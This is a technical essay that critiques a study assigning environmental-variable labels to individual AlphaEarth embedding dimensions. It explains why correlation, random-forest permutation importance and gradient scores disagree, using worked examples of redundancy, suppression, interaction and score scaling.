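Rahman laid a regular grid over a rectangle around the contiguous United States, with points 0.025° (about 2.75 km) apart. Of about 2.34 million grid points, roughly 1.73 million had usable data in each year, which gives 12.1 million samples for 2017 to 2023. These samples carry far less information than 12.1 million independent observations would, because each place appears about seven times and neighbouring places resemble each other. The study extracted the embeddings at a scale of 1 km, much coarser than AlphaEarth's own 10 metres.

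The 26 variables fall into seven groups:

| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Elevation, slope, aspect (the direction a slope faces), flow accumulation (how much land drains through a point) |
| Soil | Clay fraction, organic carbon, pH, water capacity |
| Vegetation | Mean NDVI, maximum NDVI, EVI (a greenness index similar to NDVI), leaf area index, tree cover, albedo |
| Temperature | Daytime and night-time land surface temperature, air temperature, dew point |
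| Climate | Annual precipitation, precipitation in the wettest month |
| Hydrology | Soil moisture, runoff, evapotranspiration |
| Urban | Impervious surface, night-time lights, population density |

The source maps differ in detail. Elevation has a resolution of 30 metres, but the three hydrology variables come from ERA5-Land, whose cells are about 11 km across. Around 16 neighbouring grid points therefore share one hydrology value. Eleven variables have the same value in all seven years: the terrain and soil variables, tree cover, impervious surface and population density. The variable labelled "Temp Range" in the paper's figures is the mean dew point, because the dataset kept an old column name.

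### How the three analyses worked

| | Spearman correlation | Random forests | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples for training | None needed | 309,666 to 700,000 per variable | 5,000,000 |
| Samples for the score matrix | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Models | None | 26, one per variable | 1 for all variables |
| Score | Absolute value of ρ | Permutation importance | Mean absolute gradient |

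For the forests, Rahman drew 700,000 samples from all years combined and, for each variable, dropped those with no value. This left only 309,666 samples for precipitation, air temperature and dew point, which come from PRISM, a set of US climate maps, probably in part because the rectangle includes parts of Canada and Mexico that PRISM does not cover. The precipitation and elevation forests were therefore trained on samples from partly different places, even though a dimension's label depends on comparing their scores.

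The transformer has four layers with eight attention heads each, and it trained for up to 60 passes through its five million samples.

The labels depend on the scale of the columns. The figure that compares the methods shows forest importance on a normalised scale, but the methods section does not describe the rescaling, so a reader cannot tell whether the forest labels come from raw or rescaled scores.

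### What single dimensions track

Most dimensions covary with something. Of the 64, 62 have at least one correlation above 0.3 in absolute value, 34 have one above 0.5, and six have one above 0.7. The other two dimensions, with nothing above 0.3, still get a label. Rahman describes six of the strongest dimensions in detail:

| Dimension | Strongest correlation | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
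| A57 | Annual precipitation, +0.78 | Leaf area index, +0.76; dew point, +0.74; elevation, −0.70 |
| A40 | Daytime land surface temperature, +0.78 | Soil organic carbon, −0.78 |
| A26 | Tree cover, −0.74 | Not given |
| A00 | Evapotranspiration, −0.74 | Precipitation, −0.65; soil moisture, −0.61 |
| A48 | EVI, +0.73 | Leaf area index, +0.72; NDVI, +0.71 |
| A50 | Air temperature, −0.70 | Not given |

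The sign matters for reading these dimensions. A high value of A26 means few trees, and a high value of A50 means a cold place.

Rahman gives physical reasons for the mixed profiles. Mountains affect rainfall, temperature and plant growth together, which would explain why A57 follows all of them. Organic matter decomposes faster in warm soil, so a dimension that rises with heat should fall with soil carbon, as A40 does. These explanations are plausible, but they are reasons not to name A57 or A40 after one variable. A40's correlations with daytime temperature and soil carbon are equally strong to two decimal places, so "low soil carbon" would describe it just as well as "hot by day".

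Rahman also sorted the correlation matrix to put similar rows and similar columns together. Temperature dimensions formed one block, and vegetation and hydrology dimensions formed others. Rahman takes this as a sign that training organised the embedding along physically coherent axes. Some of the pattern would appear anyway because the variables are related. For example, a dimension that follows daytime temperature will usually follow night-time temperature too. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last later clustered the dimensions by their correlations with one another. Even the best grouping was weak, scoring 0.147 on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, and they describe the dimensions as a continuum.

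### What the whole embedding predicts

With all 64 dimensions as inputs, the forests reached an R² above 0.9 for 12 of the 26 variables and above 0.7 for 20. The transformer did better on every variable and passed 0.9 for 14. (The abstract of the February paper gives the forests' figure of 12. The April paper by Rahman, Barrett and Last gives 14 for the same study.)

The forests did best on dew point and air temperature (both 0.97), followed by elevation and daytime and night-time land surface temperature (all 0.96). NDVI and EVI reached 0.94. High scores are unsurprising for variables that were training targets or come almost directly from the input images. The forests did much worse on night-time lights (0.58), population density (0.56), aspect (0.30) and flow accumulation (0.15). Rahman suggests that a 1 km scale is too coarse for the last two, which depend on the shape of individual hillsides.

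Matching rainfall to A57 alone seems to leave out a good deal of information that the other 63 dimensions carry. A57's correlation of 0.78 with annual precipitation means that it accounts for about 61% of the variance in the rainfall ranks. The forest, which uses all 64 dimensions, explains 83% of the variance in rainfall itself, and the transformer explains 92%. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on ranks and the other two on millimetres.

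The forests that predict EVI and NDVI both depend most on A57 and second most on A48. Yet both Spearman and the forests label A57 "precipitation" and A48 "EVI". The labels and rankings can differ because a dimension's label comes from comparing variables across its row, while a forest's ranking comes from comparing dimensions down a variable's column. Someone who wants to predict greenness and picks the dimension labelled "EVI" from the dictionary would miss the one the forest uses most.

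### Where the labels agree

Rahman names eight of the 11 dimensions for which Spearman and the forests chose the same variable:

- A57: annual precipitation
- A40: daytime land surface temperature
- A26: tree cover
- A48: EVI
- A50 and A42: air temperature
- A14 and A28: night-time land surface temperature

The matching dimensions tend to have the strongest correlations. This makes sense because the two methods are more likely to produce the same label when a dimension has one dominant relationship. But only 11 of the 64 dimensions (17.2%) match, and some labels would match by chance.

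Because no dimension has three matching labels, the transformer must have labelled each of these 11 dimensions differently from the other two methods. For example, Spearman and the forests both matched A57, the study's main example, to precipitation, so the transformer's gradients must be strongest for another variable. The results section doesn't give any of the transformer's labels, which appear only as lines in a network diagram.

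This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Rahman writes that the strongest relationships "converge across all three analytical methods", a point repeated in the conclusion. The results section reports the opposite: "No dimension achieves three-way concordance across all methods." Both statements could be true if "converge" is read more weakly. For instance, precipitation might come second or third in A57's gradient row, so that all three methods rate the pair highly without all ranking it first. Rahman reports no gradient scores for individual pairs that would confirm this. The published label comparison supports only the claim that some of the strongest relationships agree across two methods.

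The count of 11 may be too low. In the methods section, Rahman defines a dimension as concordant if at least two of the three methods agree, but the paper gives a number only for agreement between Spearman and the forests. Dimensions where the transformer agrees with only Spearman or only the forests would also count.

Rahman also compared the two matrices cell by cell. Across all 1,664 pairs, the absolute value of ρ and forest importance have a correlation of 0.45, which Rahman calls moderate convergence. One score therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the other. High cells in one matrix tend to be high in the other, but the labels depend only on the largest cell in each row, and the correlation doesn't measure whether those cells coincide. The comparison also leaves out the gradients.

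The two methods also differ on which kinds of variables the embedding mostly represents. Spearman correlation labels 26 of the 64 dimensions as temperature, although only four of the 26 variables are in that group. The forests spread their labels more widely, with 14 urban dimensions, 12 hydrology dimensions and 12 terrain dimensions. The urban labels are odd, because night-time lights and population density are among the variables the forests predict worst. A dimension can get an urban label by contributing to a poor prediction. The urban columns may also have larger scores, which can't be ruled out because the scaling isn't described.

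Readers have limited material for checking the labels. Rahman published the analysis code and 30 examples of the question-answering system's output on Zenodo, and offers the matched samples on request. The paper's data and code statement doesn't list the dictionary among the public files.

### Does nonlinearity explain the disagreement?

Rahman considers the lack of three-way agreement expected because each method captures something different. In Rahman's view, the labels differ mostly for dimensions with weak correlations, where subtle nonlinear effects can change the label.

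The first part of this defence is sound, but it means that a label such as "A57 is precipitation" answers only one particular question about A57, and other questions have different answers.

The idea that nonlinear effects cause most of the mismatches has less support. Using the same dataset, Rahman, Barrett and Last fitted ridge regressions, which are purely linear, and got an R² of 0.84 for precipitation and 0.98 for elevation, compared with 0.83 and 0.96 for the forests. In Morocco, El Moussaoui and colleagues set aside two unstable groups of indices and found that ridge regression beat a random forest for 30 of 32 satellite measurements averaged over time. So the forests' extra flexibility adds little to the predictions in these cases. Individual dimensions may still have curved relationships with some variables, but that seems a weak explanation for different labels on 53 of 64 dimensions.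 The two methods also differ more basically, since a forest can use all 64 dimensions and a correlation uses only one.

Rahman's later papers describe the labels with different degrees of caution. Rahman, Barrett and Last caution that calling A59 a temperature dimension does not mean that A59 alone encodes temperature, and they describe the dictionary as "useful but locally approximate". In the introduction to the May 2026 paper *Mini-JEPA Foundation Model Fleet Enables Agentic Hydrologic Intelligence*, Rahman gives no such caution and treats it as established that individual AlphaEarth dimensions encode physically meaningful properties.

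### What the validation checks test

Rahman checked the relationships once across space and once across years, then evaluated the question-answering system built on those relationships. All three evaluations produced good results, but none tested whether a dimension has the right label.

In ordinary cross-validation, a model trains on a random part of the data and predicts the rest. Here the points were 2.75 km apart and the data covered seven years, so a test sample could have a close neighbour in the training set, or even the same place in another year. The model could then score well by recognising the place. Rahman therefore divided the study area into 2° by 2° blocks, each about 220 km from north to south, and kept all samples from a block in the same fold.

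The transformer's R² fell by an average of only 0.017. The drop was 0.002 for elevation, NDVI and EVI. It was largest for runoff (0.083), precipitation in the wettest month (0.066) and clay fraction (0.046). Rahman ran this check on the forests for ten of the 26 variables and found an average drop of 0.009.

This is good evidence that the models predict well in parts of the country where they were not trained. It is weaker evidence about predictions on another continent, because most test blocks still have training blocks next to them. More importantly, the check doesn't test the dictionary's labels, because each R² comes from all 64 dimensions together. Swapping the labels of A57 and A40 would not change any R² or the average drop of 0.017. A spatial test of the labels would compute the score matrix separately in different regions and check whether the largest value in each row stays in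 the same column.

**Stability over the years.** Rahman checked the stability of each dimension separately. For each of seven years, Rahman drew 300,000 samples and recomputed the full Spearman matrix, which gives each dimension seven profiles of 26 correlations. Rahman then correlated the profiles for all 21 pairs of years and averaged the results for each dimension. The mean over all dimensions is 0.963. A57 scores 0.997, and its correlation with precipitation stays between about 0.76 and 0.82. Only A63 (0.77) and A06 (0.78) score below 0.80.

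The result rules out the possibility that the correlations come from a single year's weather or images. The test is weaker than it looks, however, because little changes between the years. Eleven of the 26 variables are constant by construction, and most of the others keep the same broad pattern. Louisiana, for example, is wetter than Arizona every year. A method that gave misleading labels in 2017 would probably give the same ones in 2023. The check also used only Spearman, so it doesn't test the labels from the forests or the transformer.

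A dimension's label can also change when its profile barely does. Suppose A57's correlations with precipitation (0.78) and leaf area index (0.76) swapped values from one year to the next while the other 24 correlations stayed the same. The label would change to leaf area index, but the correlation between the two years' profiles would still be above 0.999.

Rahman tested the question-answering system on 360 questions, with four language models taking turns to write questions, answer them and judge the answers. The average score was 3.74 out of 5. Topics with strong correlations scored higher, which Rahman sees as indirect support for the system's design. Hydrology questions averaged 3.84 and soil questions 3.64, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 0.77 across all answers.

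The system interprets the 34 dimensions whose correlation is above 0.5, even when the forests give a different label. Spearman and the forests agree on only 11 dimensions in total, so at least 23 of the 34 have a Spearman label that differs from the forests' label.

The judges could not have caught a wrong label, because their instructions defined scientific accuracy as consistency with the relationships found in the study, such as A48's positive correlation with EVI. An answer that repeated a mistaken label from the dictionary would have counted as accurate.

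## Why can correct methods give different answers?

Some disagreements between methods come from small samples or badly trained probes, and more data or better training would remove them. Redundancy, suppression and interaction would still cause disagreements even with unlimited data and a perfect probe. All three arise because a variable can depend on several dimensions at once, while each label describes only one dimension.

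The examples below use one or two dimensions and a variable y with a variance of 1. The probe always predicts y exactly, so its error is 0 before any shuffling. For a linear probe, permutation importance is then 2 × weight² × the variance of the dimension (*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, first released by Hooker and Mentch in 2019 as *Please Stop Permuting Features*). For comparison, a single dimension that equals y has a correlation of 1, a gradient of 1, a permutation importance of 2 and a drop-and-refit importance of 1.

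### Redundancy

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are both exact copies of y, so each has a correlation of 1 with y. A linear probe predicts y perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1. A very small ridge penalty sets both weights to 0.5, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares. The permutation importance of each copy is then 2 × 0.5² × 1 = 0.5, a quarter of the value for a single copy. If we drop z₁ and refit, z₂ has a weight of 1 and the probe still predicts y perfectly, so the drop-and-refit importance of z₁ is 0.

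These scores are all correct. z₁ contains everything there is to know about y, and it adds nothing to z₂.

As the number of copies grows, the permutation scores fall faster than the weights. Each of k copies gets a weight of 1/k and a score of 2/k², so four copies score 0.125 each and only 0.5 in total. A variable that many dimensions carry can therefore look as if hardly any dimension carries it. The even split comes from the ridge penalty. Lasso penalizes weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 equally, since both pairs add up to 1, but the second pair gives permutation scores of 1.62 and 0.02.

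In a random forest, the result also depends on the software. If half the trees split only on z₁ and the other half only on z₂, shuffling z₁ raises the error of the whole forest by 0.5, as before. The original method scores each tree separately. The error rises by 2 in the trees that use z₁ and doesn't change in the others, so the average is 1, twice the score for the same forest.

Hooker and Mentch show a similar conflict in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. They ranked 14 features by the standard random forest permutation score, and again by shuffling each feature and fitting a new forest. Temperature ranked high by the first method and low by the second. The dataset also records "feels-like" temperature, which probably gave the new forest most of the same information.

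AlphaEarth embeddings have some redundancy by construction. Each 10-metre embedding has unit length, so any 63 of its 64 values determine the size of the remaining one, apart from rounding, but not its sign. A sufficiently flexible probe could use this to recover part of any dimension that an analyst drops.

### Suppression

Now let z₁ = y + n and z₂ = n, where n is unrelated to y and also has a variance of 1. For example, y could be tree cover and n the effect of the sun's angle on the image. The variance of z₁ is 2, so its correlation with y is 1/√2, or 0.71. The correlation of z₂ with y is 0.

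The exact predictor is z₁ − z₂, because the subtraction removes n. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two gradients are equal in size. The permutation importances are 2 × 1² × 2 = 4 for z₁ and 2 × 1² × 1 = 2 for z₂. Without z₁, the probe has only noise and its error is 1. Without z₂, the best prediction is half of z₁ and the error is 0.5. Statisticians call z₂ a suppressor because it contains no information about y on its own, but adding it doubles the R² from 0.5 to 1.

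A researcher who labels z₂ from a gradient might conclude that it represents tree cover, although its values would stay the same if every tree disappeared. Relying on correlation instead might lead the researcher to discard z₂ and lose half of the explained variance.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they predict what a person is doing or perceiving from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal produces the measurements. Its coefficients form a pattern, which gives the change in each sensor when the signal changes. A backward model recovers the signal from the measurements, and its weights form a filter. A filter must cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, so a sensor that records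 only noise can receive a large weight. The pattern matters to a surgeon who must know where a signal originates before removing brain tissue, while someone who only wants to read the signal needs a good filter.

An embedding probe is a backward model, with dimensions in place of sensors. Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning the weights of a linear backward model into a pattern:

A = Σ_z · W · Σ_ŷ⁻¹

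W holds the weights, Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the dimensions, and Σ_ŷ is the covariance matrix of the predictions. For a single variable, the entry for dimension j is the covariance of zⱼ with the prediction, divided by the prediction's variance.

In the suppression example, the variances of z₁ and z₂ are 2 and 1 and their covariance is 1. The weights are 1 and −1, and the variance of the prediction is 1. The pattern is therefore

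- for z₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- for z₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

These are the amounts of y in z₁ = y + n and z₂ = n. The formula also handles redundancy. For two exact copies, every variance and covariance is 1, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same pattern, 1 and 1, as weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

Brain-imaging studies routinely use this conversion. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies it with almost the same example, in which one brain connection equals the behaviour minus noise and another equals the noise. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the sizes of the converted weights, because regularisation and correlations between sources can still affect their signs. Anyone who wants to read a high value of a dimension as "wet" rather than "dry" should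 check the sign separately.

Converting the weights of an ordinary least squares probe only repeats the correlation analysis, so a match between the two is not additional evidence. Ordinary least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input in the training data, so the covariance of zⱼ with the prediction equals its covariance with y itself. For a given variable, the converted weights are therefore rescaled covariances between each dimension and that variable. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* points out that converted weights use the predicted target and correlations use the actual one. This difference matters for penalised or nonlinear models, but not for ordinary least squares.

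### Interaction

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let y = z₁ · z₂. This is a continuous version of the earlier example in which two dimensions predict wetness only together. Sunlight on hillsides works similarly, because whether a north-facing slope is sunny or shady depends on the hemisphere.

The covariance of z₁ with y is the mean of z₁² · z₂, which is 1 × 0 = 0, so the Pearson correlation is 0. The Spearman correlation is also 0, because reversing the sign of z₂ reverses the sign of y without changing z₁, so y is as likely to rise with z₁ as to fall. Both correlations between z₂ and y are 0 for the same reasons.

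The joint-model scores are all positive. The slope of the output along z₁ is z₂, a standard normal variable whose mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Shuffling z₁ changes the prediction by z₂ times the difference between two random values of z₁, and the mean square of that change is 2 × 1 = 2. Without z₁, the best prediction is always 0, which gives an error of 1.

Haufe's conversion does not help here because the covariance of each dimension with the prediction is also 0. Mutual information does detect the relationship, because y is usually close to 0 when z₁ is close to 0 and varies widely when z₁ is large.

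The following table lists the scores from all the examples.

| Example | Dimension | Correlation with y | Mean absolute gradient | Permutation importance | Drop-and-refit importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension equal to y | z₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Redundancy | z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Suppression | z₁ | 0.71 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Suppression | z₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | z₁ and z₂ | 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |

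### How the label changes

Using a different score changes a dimension's label only if a different variable then ranks first for that dimension. This happens when the dimension has different roles in predicting different variables. Having exact copies of a dimension doesn't change its label by itself, because sharing the weight equally among the copies reduces each copy's permutation scores for all variables by the same factor.

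Here is an invented landscape in which precipitation p and elevation e are independent, each with a variance of 1. The embedding has two dimensions:

D1 = p
D2 = 0.8p + 0.6e

The best probe for precipitation uses D1 alone. The best probe for elevation has to subtract precipitation's contribution from D2, so it predicts elevation as (D2 − 0.8 · D1)/0.6, or 1.67 · D2 − 1.33 · D1.

| Dimension | Score | Precipitation | Elevation | Label |
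|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Correlation | 1 | 0 | Precipitation |
| D1 | Mean absolute gradient | 1 | 1.33 | Elevation |
| D1 | Permutation importance | 2 | 3.56 | Elevation |
| D1 | Drop-and-refit importance | 0.36 | 0.64 | Elevation |
| D2 | Correlation | 0.8 | 0.6 | Precipitation |
| D2 | Mean absolute gradient | 0 | 1.67 | Elevation |
| D2 | Permutation importance | 0 | 5.56 | Elevation |
| D2 | Drop-and-refit importance | 0 | 1 | Elevation |

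D1 is precipitation by definition, yet all three joint-model scores label it "elevation". The elevation probe uses D1 as a large correction, and a mistake in that correction has a larger effect than a mistake in the precipitation probe. All the relationships in this example are linear and both probes are perfect, but correlation still gives a different label from the other scores for both dimensions.

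The mismatch in Rahman's study, where Spearman and the forests agreed on 11 of 64 dimensions, could therefore occur without nonlinear effects, because joint-model scores can differ this much from correlations whenever dimensions share information. It is unknown how much of the mismatch shared information explains. When dimensions do share information, agreement between the joint-model scores would not make their label a good description of D1.

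### Inputs that the probe never saw

The perfect probes above are correct even for combinations of values that never occur together. Shuffling creates such combinations, especially when dimensions are correlated, and a trained probe has to extrapolate to them. Hooker and Mentch compare this to testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes sex, where shuffling would make half of the pregnant test cases men.

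*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives two reasons why forest scores favour correlated inputs. Trees tend to select such inputs during construction, and ordinary shuffling then gives these inputs a further advantage.

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They gave ten features fixed weights in a linear formula and added a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 2,000 observations and independent features, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked the features correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear models kept the correct ranking, but the forests and neural networks placed those two features above the other three with a weight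 of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

One experiment used forests trained on two correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. The data lay along a diagonal band, where the forests' predictions correctly did not depend on the second feature. Shuffling a feature's values to measure its importance spread the points across the whole square, including two corners that had contained no data. In those corners, each tree predicted an average from one end of the band or the other, so the predictions changed with the second feature, which therefore received a positive importance score. Neural networks had a different problem, because their predictions there varied greatly from one training run to the next.

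More data reduced the bias in the ten-feature simulation because even strongly correlated features occasionally have unusual combinations of values. More data would not be enough for AlphaEarth's 10-metre embeddings, because once shuffling changes an embedding's length, no real place has a matching embedding from which a probe could learn what to predict.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation and compared ordinary shuffling with restricted shuffling, which keeps the relationships between features. For restricted shuffling, they converted each feature to a normal scale, predicted it from the others, shuffled only the part the prediction didn't explain, and converted back. With this method, the true score of the first two features fell from 0.167 to 0.033 as their correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. Ordinary shuffling left the scores near 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network,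 and raised them for the forest.

The linear model's 0.167 is the correct score for ordinary shuffling, although Borgonovo and colleagues treat all of these departures from 0.033 as errors. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and 2 × 1² × 1/12 is 0.167. The gap between 0.167 and 0.033 is due to redundancy, not extrapolation error. Only the forest's further rise above 0.167 has to come from the model's behaviour.

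On the Boston housing data, the distortion was far larger. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with products of pairs of features, and ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots a score of about 220, although the variance of the house prices is only 84. Restricted shuffling reduced the score to 0.72, while another method that also accounts for the correlations gave 54. The random forest's scores hardly changed. A regression with products can predict prices outside the range in its training data, but a forest can't, because it predicts by averaging the training prices.

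Rahman computed permutation scores with forests. This avoids wildly wrong predictions, but it doesn't remove the bias toward correlated dimensions found by Strobl et al. and by Hooker and Mentch.

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles an input only among cases with similar values of the inputs it is correlated with. This changes what the score means as well as how accurate it is. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe conditional permutation as a more partial measure, closer to what an input adds to the others. They treat a threshold in the algorithm as a setting that makes the score more partial or more marginal. Two analysts who both report "conditional permutation importance" can therefore disagree because they chose different thresholds. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a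 letter about random forests, says that when ordinary shuffling gives a high score to an input that is merely correlated with an influential one, the result is "not outright wrong", because there is more than one concept of importance.

Gradients avoid unreal inputs because an analyst computes them at real places. But Hooker and Mentch warn that gradients can miss a threshold. If a probe's output jumps between two groups of places and no place lies near the jump, the slope is almost zero at every place, even though the dimension separates the groups completely.

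### A proposed remedy

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that drop-and-refit importance is half of conditional permutation importance if the model is the best possible predictor and the loss is squared error. Both measure how much the prediction still varies once all the other inputs are known. This is useful for deciding which inputs to keep, but inputs that are exact copies of each other score 0. Du and colleagues instead want a score that describes all the inputs that carry a predictive signal.

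Their method has three steps:

1. Convert the correlated inputs into the same number of independent factors, using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost.
2. Measure the importance of each factor, which is straightforward because the factors are independent.
3. Pass the importance back to the original inputs, according to how strongly each input changes with each factor.

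For normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1 and a linear outcome, this has a simple form. Let S be the square root of the correlation matrix, meaning the symmetric matrix that gives the correlation matrix when multiplied by itself. Then

importance of factor j = (Σ_l Sⱼₗ · βₗ)²

importance of input l = Σⱼ Sⱼₗ² · (importance of factor j)

In the first simulation of Du and colleagues, the outcome is 5X₁ plus noise, and X₂ has no effect of its own but is correlated with X₁. When the correlation is 0.8, S has 0.894 on the diagonal and 0.447 off it. The importances of the factors are (0.894 × 5)² = 20 and (0.447 × 5)² = 5. The squared entries of S, 0.8 and 0.2, are the weights that divide these importances between the variables, so X₁ gets 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 and X₂ gets 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. These sum to 25, the variance that X₁ explains. Drop-and-refit would give X₁ only 25 ×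 (1 − 0.8²) = 9 and X₂ nothing.

Du and colleagues ran four simulations with 2,000 observations each, using random forests to estimate the outcome. In the first, the results followed the formula. Drop-and-refit importance shrank at the higher correlation, while the new method gave X₁ a score of at least 16 and also assigned some importance to X₂. The second simulation used cosines of two equally important inputs. Every method ranked the inputs equally, but drop-and-refit scores and Shapley values (which average an input's contribution over every order in which inputs could be added) were much too low. The third used products of inputs. The new method ranked them correctly, but its scores were slightly too low because the forests did not fully learn the products. In the fourth, X₂ depended on the square of X₁, a case that Du and colleagues say their method does not fit well. The new method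 assigned some importance to X₂, although the outcome depended only on X₁.

The remedy solves the problem of copies that score zero, but it does not settle which label is right. In the suppression example, with y and n normally distributed and z₁ scaled to a variance of 1, the same formula gives z₁ a score of 0.75 and z₂ a score of 0.25. So a quarter of the credit goes to z₂, which has no relationship with y and gets zero from Haufe's conversion.

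The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the factors. For two exact copies of y, Du and colleagues use y itself as one factor and give each copy the full score of 1, whereas the formula above gives each of two almost exact copies about 0.5. They describe their method as a family of measures and say that what it measures depends on the transport cost, the distribution of the factors and the amount of regularisation. They also warn against using it to select inputs or draw causal conclusions, and note that estimation can be difficult in high dimensions.

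### Does disagreement reveal anything about the model?

Importance scores often disagree. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose that such disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices.

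The value function defines the model's output when only some inputs are known, so it also defines what it means for an input to be absent. The perturbation distribution determines which replacement values an analyst tries. The baseline is the point where integrated gradients starts, and the path is the route it follows from there.

Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function z₁ · z₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), only z₂ changes along the path, so z₁ gets 0 and z₂ gets 1. The function and the prediction are the same in both cases.

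The choice of value function can matter just as much. Suppose a probe uses only z₁, and z₂ is an exact copy of z₁. If we replace absent inputs with random values, z₂ never affects the output, so its Shapley value is 0. If we instead infer absent inputs from the ones we know, knowing z₂ is as good as knowing z₁, so each gets half the credit. The two results for z₂ differ only because we treated absent inputs differently, so we can't learn anything new about how the probe works from the disagreement.

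But this principle is too strong if taken literally. For a linear least-squares probe, permutation importance equals 2 × gradient² × the variance of the dimension. In the interaction example, this product is about 1.3, but the permutation importance is 2. Although the two scores use different perturbations, we can still conclude from the mismatch that the probe is not linear, which is a fact about the model.

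Disagreement can also be informative about the embedding. For a linear probe and a large sample, Hooker and Mentch's results imply that

share of zⱼ that the other dimensions predict linearly = 1 − 2 × (drop-and-refit importance) / (permutation importance)

This correctly gives 1 for the exact copies and 0.5 for each dimension in the suppression example. If the probe is accurate and the shuffled inputs are realistic, a dimension with no correlation but high permutation importance must be a suppressor, take part in an interaction, or relate to the variable through a curve that changes direction. An analyst who knows the formulas can learn from such a mismatch, even though it isn't evidence of an error in either method.

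Sarpong and Commey wrote their principle for explanations of single predictions. Rahman's scores are averages over many places, so the principle applies to the AlphaEarth labels only by analogy. Their procedure for investigating a disagreement is still useful. The steps, in order, are to check that both methods explain the same output, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error. Rahman's comparison would fail the first step, because Spearman correlation involves no probe and the forests and the transformer are separately trained models. Computing gradients and permutation importance on the same transformer, with standardised dimensions, would show how much of the disagreement between the forest and transformer labels comes from the scores and how much from the models.

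## How do scaling and overlapping variables change the labels?

A single method applied to a single embedding can still give a dimension two different labels, because there are two ways to read a score matrix. Reading along a row answers the question "which variable does this dimension follow most?" Reading down a column answers "which dimension best predicts this variable?" Here are invented forest importances for two dimensions:

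| | Temperature | Night lights |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D2 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Night lights has the larger score in both rows, so both dimensions get that label. Down the columns, D2 is the better predictor of night lights and D1 is the better predictor of temperature, even though D1 is labeled "night lights".

The two readings agree for some AlphaEarth dimensions and conflict for others. In *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, the random forest for daytime land surface temperature depends most on A40, and daytime temperature also has the highest score in A40's row. The readings conflict for A57, which has the row label "precipitation" but has the highest score in the NDVI and EVI columns. Using columns alone would leave at least 38 of the 64 dimensions without a label, because 26 variables have at most 26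 top dimensions.

### Putting the columns on one scale

A row label compares scores from separate forests, which may not share a scale. If the analyst measures importance as an increase in squared error, the precipitation scores are in square millimetres, and switching to metres divides them all by a million. Measuring the loss of R² instead removes the units. Even then, some columns have larger totals than others, because their forests predict better or because fewer dimensions duplicate the information.

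A common fix is to divide each column by its sum, so that each score becomes a share of the variable's total importance. In the example, the temperature column sums to 0.35 and the night lights column to 0.80. Another option is to multiply each share by the forest's R², which gives less weight to variables the forest predicts badly. The last line below does this with the R² values Rahman reports for air temperature (0.97) and night lights (0.58).

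| Scale | D1: temperature / night lights | D1 label | D2: temperature / night lights | D2 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw importance | 0.20 / 0.30 | Night lights | 0.15 / 0.50 | Night lights |
| Share of column | 0.57 / 0.38 | Temperature | 0.43 / 0.63 | Night lights |
| Share × R² | 0.55 / 0.22 | Temperature | 0.42 / 0.36 | Temperature |

All three scales are defensible, and each gives different labels. The column readings do not change, because each step multiplies every entry in a column by the same number.

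Shares also favor variables whose importance is spread evenly across the dimensions. Suppose three of 64 dimensions hold 90% of the importance for elevation, and the other 61 split the remaining 10%, or 0.0016 each. Suppose every dimension has an equal share of the importance for population density, 1/64 or 0.0156. If these are the only two variables, 61 dimensions get the label "population density", even if the forest barely predicts it. Something like this could explain the 14 urban labels from Rahman's forests, but the paper does not give enough detail about the scaling to tell.

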